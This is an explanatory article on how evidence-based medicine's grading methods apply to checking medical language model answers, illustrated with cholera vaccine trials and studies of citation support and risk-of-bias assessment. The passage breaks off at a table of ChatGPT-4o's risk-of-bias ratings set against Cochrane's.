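# Evidence-based medicine as a model for checking the outputs of medical language models

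## How evidence-based medicine judges a claim, and how a medical language model makes one

Evidence-based medicine (EBM) is a way of making decisions about patients that combines the best research evidence, clinical expertise and the patient's preferences. It took shape at McMaster University in Canada in the 1980s and early 1990s, and most bodies that write treatment guidelines now follow some version of it. EBM includes explicit procedures for judging how far research supports a medical statement. Doctors and patients now put medical questions to large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. The answers consist of claims, meaning single checkable statements such as "this vaccine halves the risk of cholera", and EBM's procedures may help judge whether research supports them. How well EBM can do this depends on what its grades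 measure and where a model's sentences come from.

### Where the method came from

McMaster's medical school opened in the late 1960s and taught from clinical problems instead of lectures, so its students had to find and judge research for themselves. In the early 1980s the epidemiologist David Sackett and colleagues there published a series of articles on how to read a clinical journal. Gordon Guyatt, also at McMaster, coined the phrase "evidence-based medicine" in 1991, according to *The McMaster Health Information Research Unit* (Lokker, McKibbon and colleagues, 2024). He had first called the approach "scientific medicine", but colleagues objected because the name implied that their existing practice was unscientific. In 1992 Guyatt and a working group presented the idea in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* as a new way to teach medicine. They argued that doctors should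 rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and reasoning from the mechanism of a disease, and more on clinical studies that they have learned to appraise.

Critics saw this as medicine by recipe. Sackett and colleagues replied in 1996 by defining EBM as the "conscientious, explicit and judicious use of current best evidence" in decisions about individual patients, a definition that textbooks still repeat. They added that a doctor has to integrate that evidence with clinical expertise, which they said includes attention to the patient's situation and preferences. Later accounts usually list preferences as a third part, separate from evidence and expertise.

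All three matter when, for example, an aid worker asks about a cholera vaccine. Research can establish that two doses, two weeks apart, lower the risk. A clinician has to notice if the aid worker flies out in five days, too soon to finish the course, or is pregnant, since the main trials excluded pregnant women. Trials cannot determine whether the aid worker will think a partial reduction in a small risk is worth the bother.

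### A question that research can answer

"Does the cholera vaccine work?" is a fair question, but no trial has ever tested it in that form. EBM starts by rewriting such a question in four parts, under the acronym PICO: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Lokker and colleagues trace the scheme to a 1995 editorial in *ACP Journal Club*, a digest of clinical research. For Shanchol, an oral vaccine of killed cholera bacteria from an Indian manufacturer, one version reads:

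- Population: people aged one year or older, not pregnant, who live where cholera is endemic
- Intervention: two doses of Shanchol, at least 14 days apart
- Comparison: a placebo, or no vaccine
- Outcome: a case of cholera, confirmed by stool culture, in the first year

*Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera* (Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues, 2024) addresses questions of this kind. It is a systematic review, a study that uses a stated method to find, appraise and combine all the research on one question, and was written for Cochrane, the best-known producer of such reviews. The reviewers found two trials of the two-dose course, one in Kolkata and one in Dhaka.

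Changing any line of the PICO changes the question. The comparison differed between the Kolkata and Dhaka trials, although the review's summary table lists "placebo" for both. The Kolkata control group drank a dose of killed *E. coli* that looked exactly like the vaccine, while the Dhaka control group got nothing and knew it. The outcome line matters more. In a separate Dhaka trial, a single dose of the vaccine cut all cholera by 40% over six months and severe, dehydrating cholera by 63%, so either figure could be given in answer to "does it work?"

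### From a ranking of designs to GRADE

Early EBM graded evidence mainly by type of study. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatment at random, so in a large trial the groups should be alike in everything else. In an observational study of a vaccine, vaccinated people may also have cleaner water, more schooling or a clinic nearby, any of which could affect whether they fall ill. Case reports have no comparison group.

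In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) included a typical ranking of evidence in one of the prompts they used to test language models. Systematic reviews of randomised trials whose results agree rank highest (level 1a), followed by single randomised trials with precise results (level 1b). Next come cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and then case-control studies, which start from people who fell ill and look back at what they had been exposed to. Case series are level 4 and expert opinion is level 5.

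Such a ladder is easy to teach and easy to put in a prompt, but it grades evidence mostly by study design. A sloppy trial can outrank a careful cohort study, and a trial keeps its high rank even if it studied the wrong patients. Organisations also used their own ladders, with different letters and numerals, so the same evidence could carry different labels in different guidelines. In 2000 a group of methodologists, clinicians and guideline writers began work on a common replacement, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, now use or endorse it.

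GRADE assessors consider all the studies that bear on one outcome of one PICO question and rate the certainty of that evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Certainty means how confident one can be that the true effect is close to the estimate. The starting level still depends on study design. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low, though newer guidance lets observational studies start higher if the assessors examine confounding in detail with a dedicated tool. The assessors then look for five reasons to lower the rating, usually by one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

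- Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in how a study was designed, run or reported distorted its result. The two-dose Dhaka trial had no placebo, and people who know they are vaccinated may be slower to visit a clinic with diarrhoea. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues still judged the risk from this to be low, partly because the trial had found no sign of such an effect for another diarrhoeal disease. Xu, Tiffany and colleagues (2025), in *Protection from killed whole-cell cholera vaccines*, rated the same trial at high risk in a few respects, masking among them.
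- Inconsistency means that the studies differ by more than chance would produce and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness means that the patients, treatment, comparison or outcome in the studies differ from those in the question. A US advisory committee met this problem with another oral vaccine, CVD 103-HgR. In *Cholera Vaccine* (2022) it rated the evidence that the vaccine prevents cholera in children as moderate, because the trials had measured children's immune responses and inferred protection from them.
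- Imprecision means too few people or too few events. The same committee rated safety in children as low, since only 468 children had received the vaccine and 75 a placebo.
- Publication bias arises when studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished. The usual check is a plot of small studies against large ones. The Cochrane team planned to draw it only for an outcome with ten or more studies, and they had five trials in all.

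Assessors can also rate evidence up, mostly when it is observational, for any of three reasons: the effect is large (by convention, the risk is at least halved or doubled), the effect grows with the dose, or any plausible remaining difference between the groups would have hidden the effect instead of creating it. Xu and colleagues combined observational studies of cholera vaccination and found two doses 69% effective a year later, which passes the usual threshold for a large effect. But nine of their ten observational studies relied on people's own reports of whether they had been vaccinated, backed by a vaccination card if they still had one. Assessors do not normally rate up evidence that has a flaw like this, so the vaccine evidence would probably stay rated low or drop further.

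Evidence-based medicine rates certainty separately for each outcome. For CVD 103-HgR in adults, the US committee had high certainty that the vaccine works and low certainty that it is safe, because relatively few people had taken the current formulation. These two ratings are not averaged into "moderate". The NITAG Resource Center, a website for national vaccine advisory groups, lists separate GRADE tables for oral cholera vaccines on general safety, safety in pregnancy, protection against any cholera and protection against severe cholera, with the protection tables further divided by age group.

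Certainty is also separate from the strength of a recommendation, which GRADE users call strong or weak (also called conditional). Strength depends on certainty, but also on the size of the benefit, the harms, what patients value and what the treatment costs. A doctor can be very sure that a vaccine prevents a third of cholera cases and still not recommend it to someone in Oslo, who has almost no risk of cholera. A shortage can also lead a group to recommend a less protective option. In October 2022 the group that allocates the world's emergency cholera vaccine stockpile switched outbreak campaigns from two doses to one because countries were asking for more vaccine than there was, although Xu and colleagues found that protection from one dose fades faster.

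### One vaccine, several grades

The Kolkata trial shows where the numbers in a Cochrane review come from. Sur, Kanungo and colleagues (2011), in *Efficacy of a Low-Cost, Inactivated Whole-Cell Oral Cholera Vaccine*, counted 11 cases of cholera among 31,932 vaccinated people in the first year and 23 among 34,968 people on placebo. That is 3.4 cases per 10,000 against 6.6. Dividing the first by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.52, and after statistical adjustment the figure is 0.55. A risk ratio of 1 would mean no effect. To turn it into vaccine efficacy, the share of cases that the vaccine prevents, subtract it from one:

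vaccine efficacy = (1 − risk ratio) × 100%

The risk ratio of 0.55 in Kolkata therefore means a 45% reduction in risk. In Dhaka the corresponding risk ratio was 0.69, a 31% reduction. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues averaged the two on a logarithmic scale, giving 61.5% of the weight to Dhaka, the more precise trial, and 38.5% to Kolkata. The result was 0.63, a 37% reduction. The table lists it with their other results for Shanchol. The 95% interval is roughly the range of risk ratios that fit the data.

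| Doses | Outcome | Follow-up, as labelled | Trials | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Efficacy | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Any cholera | 1 year | 2 | 0.63 (0.47–0.85) | 37% | High |
| Two | Any cholera | 2 years | 2 | 0.36 (0.16–0.81) | 64% | Moderate |
| Two | Any cholera | 5 years | 1 | 0.20 (0.15–0.26) | 80% | High |
| One | Any cholera | 6 months | 1 | 0.60 (0.47–0.77) | 40% | High |
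| One | Any cholera | 2 years | 1 | 0.61 (0.53–0.70) | 39% | High |
| One | Severe cholera | 6 months | 1 | 0.37 (0.28–0.50) | 63% | High |
| One | Severe cholera | 2 years | 1 | 0.50 (0.42–0.60) | 50% | High |

Polzak and colleagues reprint these results in the appendix to their MedEvidence paper. MedEvidence tests whether models can reach the same conclusions as Cochrane reviewers when given the same studies. The best of 24 models did so 62% of the time.

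The sentence "Shanchol prevents cholera" has no single grade because it leaves out the number of doses, the length of follow-up and the severity of the disease. Depending on how one fills those in, it could match any of seven rows. This is a problem for the commercial products that print one grade beside an answer.

The second row is rated moderate because the two trials behind it disagreed at two years. The first row rests on the same two randomised trials, so a ranking by study design alone would rate both rows the same. At one year the trials' risk ratios were 0.55 and 0.69, a difference that chance could explain. At two years they were 0.24 and 0.55. Reviewers measure such differences with I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance would produce. It is calculated from a test statistic, Q, and the number of studies. For two trials, I² = (Q − 1)/Q, or zero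 if that is negative. At one year Q was 0.56, so I² is 0%. At two years Q was 19.91, so I² is 95%, and the reviewers lowered the rating by one level for inconsistency.

They did not do so every time. Their review also covers Dukoral, a related vaccine with an added piece of cholera toxin. Its two trials gave risk ratios of 0.14 (Peruvian military volunteers, five months) and 0.39 (a general population, two years), for an I² of 96%, yet the reviewers kept that evidence at high. The difference could be defended, since the Dukoral trials had different participants and follow-up times, and GRADE lowers the rating only for unexplained disagreement. But in discussing certainty, the reviewers mention only limitations in how the trials were designed or run. The five-year Shanchol result is also odd. It comes from Kolkata alone, and without the discordant trial the evidence is graded high again.

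GRADE gives reviewers a structured way to make judgements and show where they made them. Two competent teams can grade the same evidence one level apart, so a published grade may not be the only right answer to mark a model against.

The grade also depends on the exact claim. The reviewers note that the two-year trials differed in the size of the effect. Both found fewer cases among the vaccinated, so the evidence better supports the claim that two doses reduce cholera in that period than the claim that they reduce it by 64%. A model that leaves out the 64%, or adds it to a claim that gave no figure, has changed the claim being graded.

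### Where a model's sentence comes from

A language model produces a sentence about Shanchol without following any procedure like this. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the program predicts text well. The training text contains plenty of medicine, from journal abstracts to patient forums, but only the weights remain afterwards, with no index of which document contributed what. To answer a question, the model generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it, without looking up any trials. A sentence may closely match a Cochrane abstract or a manufacturer's press release, or blend the two, and neither the reader nor the model's developer can easily tell which. If the user asks for a reference, the model generates it in the same way, and can combine real authors and a plausible title into a citation for a paper that does not exist.

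Retrieval-augmented generation is the common remedy. The system fetches documents first and the model writes its answer from them. In outline:

1. The system turns the user's question into a search.
2. A search engine returns the best-matching documents or passages from a collection such as PubMed, the main index of medical articles.
3. The system pastes those passages into the model's input, next to the question.
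4. The model generates an answer, still by continuing text, but now with the passages in front of it.

This helps a good deal. The collection can be current when the training data are not, which matters because PubMed gains almost a million articles a year, according to Lokker and colleagues. The reader also gets sources to open and check.

Retrieval also has its own problems. A basic search ranks passages by how well they match the question, so it may rank a poor study highly. The retrieved passage may also leave out important context. The web page for the cholera review, Cochrane's *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, opens with key messages, one of which is that two doses of Shanchol reduce cases "for five years". The grades of certainty appear only much further down, in the abstract, so a system that retrieves only the top of the page gives the model the conclusion without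 its certainty. Polzak and colleagues note that many existing systems work from abstracts alone because of publishers' licences.

In the MedEvidence tests, the model generated its citations as part of its answer. Each article appeared in the input under a header with its title, date and PubMed number, and the prompt called for a full answer "citing each fact with the Article ID in brackets". Most models could write "Shanchol protects for several years" with no documents at all. Given cholera papers and told to cite them, a model may still write that sentence from its training, then add the number of whichever paper seems to fit. In other systems, a separate program adds citations afterwards by finding the passage that most resembles each finished sentence. With either method, the cited paper may have played no part in producing the sentence, so the citation only suggests where to look, and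 someone still has to read the paper.

### What "supported" can mean

Suppose a model writes that two doses of Shanchol cut the risk of cholera by 80% over five years, and cites the Cochrane review. "Supported" can mean several things, and whether this claim is supported depends on which one is meant.

One question is whether the source, read as written, states or entails the claim. From here on, "supported" has this narrow sense. The Cochrane abstract reports an efficacy of 80% "at five-year follow-up". Most checkers, human or automatic, would pass the sentence, though a strict one might notice that "at" has become "over".

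The model's 80% matches a respected source, a Cochrane review citing a large, randomised, double-blind trial in Kolkata, but it is about 15 points too high for the full five years. It seems to describe the fifth year alone. The review's two-year row for Kolkata has 30,532 vaccinated people and 33,466 on placebo, exactly the numbers that Sur and colleagues list as still at risk when the second year began. Efficacy was 77% within that year and 67% over the first two years together. The five-year row likewise appears to cover only the final year. *Cholera vaccine yields 5-year protection, finds acceptance*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, gives 69 cases among 31,932 vaccinated people and 219 among 34,968 on placebo over the full five years. That makes a risk ratio of about 0.35 and an efficacy of about 65%. Kanungo, Desai and colleagues (2015) give the same cumulative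 efficacy in *An Open Label Non-inferiority Trial Assessing Vibriocidal Response*.

The review's margins of error need the same care. For the Kolkata trial at two years, it gives a risk ratio of 0.24 with an interval from 0.19 to 0.30. Sur and colleagues had only 54 cases that year, 9 against 45, and calculated that the efficacy could be as low as 55%, a risk ratio of 0.45. The review's interval looks much too narrow, and intervals that are too narrow make trials appear to disagree more than they do. With an interval that fits 54 cases and the Dhaka figures unchanged, I² falls from 95% to roughly 75%. The downgrade to moderate might well still stand, but nobody would find the problem by comparing a model's sentence with the abstract.

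A reader may also want to know whether the rest of the evidence agrees. In the Cochrane table, efficacy rises over time from 37% to 80%, which would be strange for a vaccine. Sur and colleagues had noticed the weak first year in Kolkata and attributed it to chance. A later synthesis by Xu and colleagues drew on a wider set of trials, including trials of earlier versions of the vaccine. It estimated that two-dose efficacy falls from 55% a year after vaccination to 44% after four years (interval 25% to 59%). A checker who read only the cited review would not learn of this decline.

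The claim must also apply to the patient, and 80% is far too high for a three-year-old. In Kolkata, efficacy over three years was 43% in children vaccinated between the ages of one and four, against 88% in those aged five to fourteen. Xu and colleagues likewise found about half as much protection in under-fives as in older people. The child also won't get Shanchol, because its manufacturer stopped making it in 2023. The emergency stockpile now holds Euvichol-Plus, which contains the same bacterial strains, and Euvichol-S, which contains some of them. Regulators licensed both on immune responses instead of cases of cholera. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues think it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to Euvichol and Euvichol-Plus, since the vaccines produce comparable antibody responses. They are probably right about short-term protection, but Ivers, Guillaume and colleagues (2026), in *5-Year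 effectiveness of an oral cholera vaccine in a cholera outbreak*, still describe the data on how long Euvichol's protection lasts as limited. This is GRADE's directness problem again, applied to one child instead of a body of studies, and judging it requires knowing the child's age and which vaccine the clinic has.

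## Checking that a cited source supports the statement: SourceCheckup

The narrow sense of "supported" is the easiest to test, because a careful reader only has to open the page that a model cited and look for the claim. Paying doctors to do this for thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so researchers at Stanford University automated most of it in a set of programs called SourceCheckup. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran it on seven popular language models with 800 medical questions, which yielded about 58,000 pairs of a claim and a source.

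### From a question to a verdict

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure step by step in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, an earlier preprint on five models.

1. GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, receives the text of a medical web page and writes a question that the page can answer. For the preprint the pages came from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. The researchers wanted new questions because models may have memorised the published exam sets.
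2. Each model under test gives a short answer and a list of links to its sources.
3. GPT-4 splits the answer into claims. One answer gave the share of people with a certain genetic make-up who had disease from iron overload, 28.4% of men and 1.2% of women. That became two claims, one for each figure.
4. A program downloads every linked page, and GPT-4 compares each claim with each page.

An answer with six claims and two links therefore produces twelve pairs. The published total averages about ten pairs per answer. A claim counts as supported if at least one of the linked pages contains the information. The researchers chose this rule because some models put a footnote after each sentence and others list all their links at the end. The rule is generous, because a claim passes even if its own footnote leads to the wrong page, as long as another link in the answer has the fact.

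SourceCheckup's results depend on GPT-4's verdicts in the last step, so the researchers compared them with doctors' verdicts. In the preprint, three doctors judged 284 pairs, and GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 88% of the time. Compared with each doctor separately, it matched 81% to 88% of verdicts. Two doctors agreed with each other 85% of the time on average, so GPT-4 did about as well as a fourth doctor would have. The 88% match with the majority doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than a doctor, because a majority verdict is steadier than one person's opinion.

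Doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that GPT-4 had marked as unsupported, and agreed on 105. This is good evidence that the failures are real, but it doesn't show how many claims GPT-4 wrongly passed. For the published study, independent assessments by doctors again supported the results. Later checkers perform similarly. In *MedProbeBench* (2026), which tests how well models write medical guidelines, a checker built on GPT-4.1 reached a kappa of 0.79 against three senior medical experts on 200 pairs. Kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect.

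### Links, claims and whole answers

A link has to open before anyone can check the source. In the preprint's tests from January 2024, 99% of links from GPT-4 with web search opened, compared with 41% to 69% for four models without search. Most of the dead links probably never led to a real page. The researchers looked up samples of 250 dead links in the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages, and found copies for at most 6.5%.

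Web search has largely solved that problem, but pages also disappear. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with search 11,200 real questions from 28 online forums, covering medicine and many other subjects. Between 2.1% and 15.5% of the citations were dead links, depending on the model. One pointed to a US climate assessment on a government site that had closed some months before.

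Far more claims fail when the cited page is read. In the published SourceCheckup study, about 30% of the claims from GPT-4o with web search had no support in any source the model gave. Some sources contradicted the claim. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), a plain-language account of the preprint, describes an answer stating that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone. The cited paper had concluded that this assumption "lacks support in the findings".

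Nearly half of GPT-4o's answers contained at least one unsupported claim. Across the seven models, between 50% and 90% of answers did.

### Why whole answers fail more often than claims

An answer counts as fully supported only if every claim in it is. If each claim has a probability *p* of being supported, and the claims succeed or fail independently, then for an answer with *n* claims:

share of answers fully supported = pⁿ

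With *p* at 70%, an answer with two claims is fully supported 49% of the time and an answer with six claims only 12% of the time. In the preprint, GPT-4 with search averaged 6.18 claims per answer. If GPT-4o's answers were about as long and its errors were independent, roughly one answer in nine would have been fully supported, but slightly more than half were. Variation in length explains some of the gap, because short answers are easier to get entirely right. It can't plausibly explain most of it, so the errors must cluster in some answers.

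The 30% figure describes very few individual answers, because all the unsupported claims are in the nearly half of answers that aren't fully supported. If those answers are of ordinary length, more than 60% of their claims are unsupported (30 divided by a little under 50). A reader tends to get either a fully supported answer or one with serious gaps, so someone who finds one unsupported claim has good reason to distrust the rest of that answer.

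The preprint suggests two causes. GPT-4 with search gave no source at all in over 20% of its answers, even though the prompt asked for sources, and this left every claim in those answers unsupported. Support also depended on where the questions came from. About 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages were fully supported, against about 30% for questions based on Reddit. Patients write more like Reddit users, so they are likely to get the less well-supported answers.

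Errors cluster less in the newer data from Seo and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet misrepresented its source in 13.1% of citations and gave an average of 12.7 citations per answer. If the errors were independent, about 83% of answers would have contained at least one bad citation, but 62.9% did. A model that cites this many sources can represent about seven in eight correctly and still misrepresent at least one in most of its answers.

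### Newer models and stricter tests

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and much better models have replaced it. Their citations have not improved as clearly as one might expect, partly because each group of researchers measures citation support differently.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) covers the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. For medical questions, an automated checker found support in the cited pages for 47.1% of statements. The researchers knew that the checker made mistakes, so two people checked 100 statements by hand, and the researchers used the results to correct the total with a formula from the study of diagnostic tests:

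corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of truly supported statements that the checker passes, and specificity is the share of unsupported statements that it fails. If a hypothetical checker had a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, an observed support rate of 47.1% would be corrected to (0.471 − 0.10) / 0.65, or 57%. The study's own correction gave 56.7%. It also widened the interval from 46.1–48.2% to 45.3–68.6%, because the corrected estimate depended heavily on 100 hand-checked statements. Most published support rates have no such correction, so their narrow intervals probably understate the uncertainty.

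Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, set a harder task. They gave 14 models the relevant sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and 222 questions that the guidelines could answer. The prompt told the models to follow each claim with an exact quotation. A program checked that the quotation really appeared in the guideline, and another model judged whether the quotation alone supported every detail of the claim. For claims that went beyond their quotations, the researchers then had that same model search the guideline sections for the missing evidence. Results for seven of the models:

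| Model | Claims with an exact quotation | Claims fully supported by quotation | Claims supported by quotation or by the sections provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
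| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Claude Opus 5 scores either 37% or 85% for the same sentences, depending on how much of the guideline counts as the source. One of its answers recommended that a pregnant woman take 81 mg of aspirin a day, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The accompanying quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Starting at 12 weeks is standard advice, but a doctor reading only the quotation could not have confirmed it. Claude's sentences also tended to be longer, so each quotation had more to support, but GPT-5.4 did better at every sentence length.

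The last column is the closer of the two to what SourceCheckup measures. Its results look encouraging for the larger models, but the researchers had made sure that the guidelines contained the answers, and they call their setup close to a best case. They also checked the judging model against human readers on just 70 examples, and the readers were two of the paper's authors.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who examined the internals of a retrieval-augmented model. They found that adding a citation and using the cited passage were separate in that model, so even a neat quotation may not have contributed to the claim beside it.

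More searching does not necessarily make cited claims more accurate. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested "deep research" agents, which read many web pages and write a long report. The tests were not specific to medicine. As the agents searched more, the factual accuracy of their cited claims fell, while surface measures of citation quality stayed about the same.

### When the source is relevant but too weak

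Checkers are fairly good at catching a claim that is unrelated to its source, but much worse at catching one that is slightly too strong. In an earlier example, a model changed a vaccine's efficacy "at" five years to its efficacy "over" five years.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, built a test of this called ForceBench. It tests the checkers, and it isn't an estimate of how often models exaggerate. Each item has one real passage and two claims about it. The passage justifies the first claim, and the second is the same claim made stronger in one respect:

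- Relation: an association becomes a cause.
- Modality: a possibility becomes a certainty. A passage says that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and the claim says that they were.
- Scope: a trial in children with prolonged epileptic seizures becomes evidence about patients in general.
- Time: a dated finding or a prediction becomes a statement about the present.
- Number: a range becomes a single figure. A passage says that one person with Ebola typically infects 1.5 to 2 others, and the claim says 2.

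These overlap with what GRADE assessors look for. Scope is close to directness, and replacing a range with one figure hides imprecision. But GRADE assessors judge how far the studies can be trusted, while the ForceBench annotators accepted the passage as written and ignored whether the claim was true.

A good checker should give the stronger claim a lower score. Wang and colleagues tested four models as checkers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 198 pairs of claims. When an ordinary prompt asked whether the passage supported the claim, the models scored the stronger claim as high as the weaker one, or higher, 47.2% of the time. Counting the words that the claim and passage shared made this mistake only 32.8% of the time. The comparison is a bit unfair to the models because they could choose only between full, partial and no support, so they often gave both claims the same score,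 and ties counted as failures. But a tie is still a failure for anyone who wants the checker to identify the exaggerated claim.

Prompting the models to consider how strong a claim the passage could justify lowered the failure rate to 24.5%. The rate fell by the same amount whether or not the prompt listed the five kinds of exaggeration, so the improvement came mainly from the instruction to consider strength. Changes in numbers, dates and degrees of certainty were harder to catch than changes from association to cause, which usually show in a single word.

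SourceCheckup used GPT-4 for an ordinary check of whether the page contained the information needed to support the claim. Some of the roughly 70% of claims that passed were probably too strong for their sources. We can't estimate how many from ForceBench, because its items were chosen to be difficult, but the true rate of support is more likely to be below 70% than above it.

### True claims that fail and bad sources that pass

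Some true claims fail the check. In another case from Stanford HAI, GPT-4 with search recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current through the patient in one direction. The cited page discussed only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and need less energy. SourceCheckup correctly marked the claim as unsupported, even though resuscitation guidelines have long given 360 joules as the dose for monophasic machines. A finding that 30% of claims are unsupported therefore doesn't mean that 30% are false.

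The opposite error, passing a claim because it matches a worthless source, is more dangerous. For example, the journal may have retracted the source, which means formally withdrawing it for misconduct or serious error. Retracted papers usually stay online with a notice attached. SourceCheckup's procedure doesn't check for this notice, so a claim taken faithfully from a retracted paper would normally pass.

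Models do use retracted papers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of nine AI tools in the summer of 2025 on 15 retracted articles, the ten most cited and five recent ones. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, for relevant articles, for a summary of the retracted article, and finally whether and why it had been retracted. Depending on the tool, the topic overviews included between 2 and 8 of the 15 articles without a warning. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are sold specifically for research, did not answer all five correctly for any article. Under the strict scoring, an answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. That seems fair, because a reader could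 easily take "controversial" to mean that experts disagree.

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models answered that the article had not been retracted. They made the opposite mistake only 28 times in a comparison set of 34,070 sound articles, so "not retracted" seems close to a default answer. The obvious remedy is to look each paper up in a database of retractions, such as Retraction Watch's, before the model reads it. This takes little work and needs no judgement from the model.

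Models also cite papers that don't exist, which is a different problem. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave three models the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked which study had reached each one. DeepSeek-V3 invented a reference in 82 of its answers, Grok 3 in 15 and ChatGPT-4o in 5. DeepSeek also invented references for all 20 sound papers in a comparison group, so it had trouble finding papers in general. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, but the questions practically asked for those papers, and it mentioned the retraction in more than 60% of the 74. Its failures were the rest of the 74, which presented a withdrawn finding without a warning.

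SourceCheckup handles invented references well. They have no page to download, so a claim that cites one fails unless another source supports it. SourceCheckup does not protect against invented data in a real paper, because the text of that paper does support the model's claim.

A source can be unsuitable without being fraudulent. Seo and colleagues scored suitability separately from support. For example, they treated a personal blog as acceptable for a cooking question but unsuitable for a medical one. Across all subjects, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable types of source and 30.6% misrepresented what the source said, but the two faults rarely went together in the same model. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A ranking based only on support would put Claude Haiku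 far ahead, partly because it would give credit for accurate citations of unsuitable sources such as blogs. On one question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs.

Sorting sources by type has the same weakness as the old hierarchies of evidence. A government page or a peer-reviewed article may be based on a poor trial. To find out, someone has to read how the researchers ran the trial and judge its risk of bias.

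## Judging the risk of bias in a trial: language models against Cochrane reviewers

A badly run trial can produce a convincing result. If the doctors recruiting patients could guess the next assignment and steered healthier people towards the new drug, the drug would look better than it is. A citation check would not reveal this, so EBM requires reviewers to appraise each study before they rely on it. Models don't reliably do this on their own, and those in the MedEvidence tests lacked scepticism when they combined studies.

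Experienced reviewers took an average of 31.5 minutes to appraise each trial in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025). Appraising one trial for each of a million answers would therefore take 525,000 hours, or nearly 300 people working for a year. Reviewers could reuse saved ratings, but they apply Cochrane's tool to one result at a time, so a rating for a trial's result on deaths may not apply to its result on pain. Published reviews also lag behind the research. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) cites a median of 2.2 years between registering a review and publishing it. The model that Huang, Lai and colleagues tested took 1.9 minutes per trial, so a machine could do the work if its judgements were good enough.

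### What a reviewer looks for

Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, released in 2019. It covers five domains, each with three to seven signalling questions that reviewers answer with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information".

| Domain | One signalling question, paraphrased | What a reviewer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | Did the next assignment stay hidden until the patient had joined? | A central office or sealed, numbered envelopes |
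| 2. Deviations from the intended treatment | Did patients know which treatment they were getting? | An identical placebo; patients who switched treatment or got extra care |
| 3. Missing data | Did the researchers have results for all or nearly all patients? | How many people dropped out of each group, and why |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | Did the people assessing the outcome know who had received what? | Blinded assessors, or an outcome such as death that opinion hardly affects |
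| 5. Selection of the reported result | Did the analysis follow a plan fixed before anyone saw the results? | A protocol or registry entry to compare with the paper |

A flowchart turns the answers in each domain into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The overall rating is normally the worst domain rating, though ratings of "some concerns" in several domains can add up to "high risk".

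Domain 2 has one version for reviewers who want to know the effect of being assigned to a treatment, whether or not patients took it, and another for those who want to know the effect of adhering to it. A patient who stops taking the treatment matters much more in the second version.

### Agreement and chance

Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, drew one trial from each of 100 Cochrane reviews. They used 25 trials to develop a prompt and tested the February 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o on the other 75. The Cochrane reviewers had rated all 75 with the older tool, RoB 1, which asks for a direct rating in each domain, without signalling questions or flowcharts. ChatGPT saw only the methods section of each paper. The overall ratings compare as follows:

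| Cochrane's rating | ChatGPT: low | ChatGPT: unclear | ChatGPT: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 5 | 0 | 12 |
| Unclear | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| High | 12 | 13 | 28 | 53 |
| Total | 24 | 21 | 30 | 75 |

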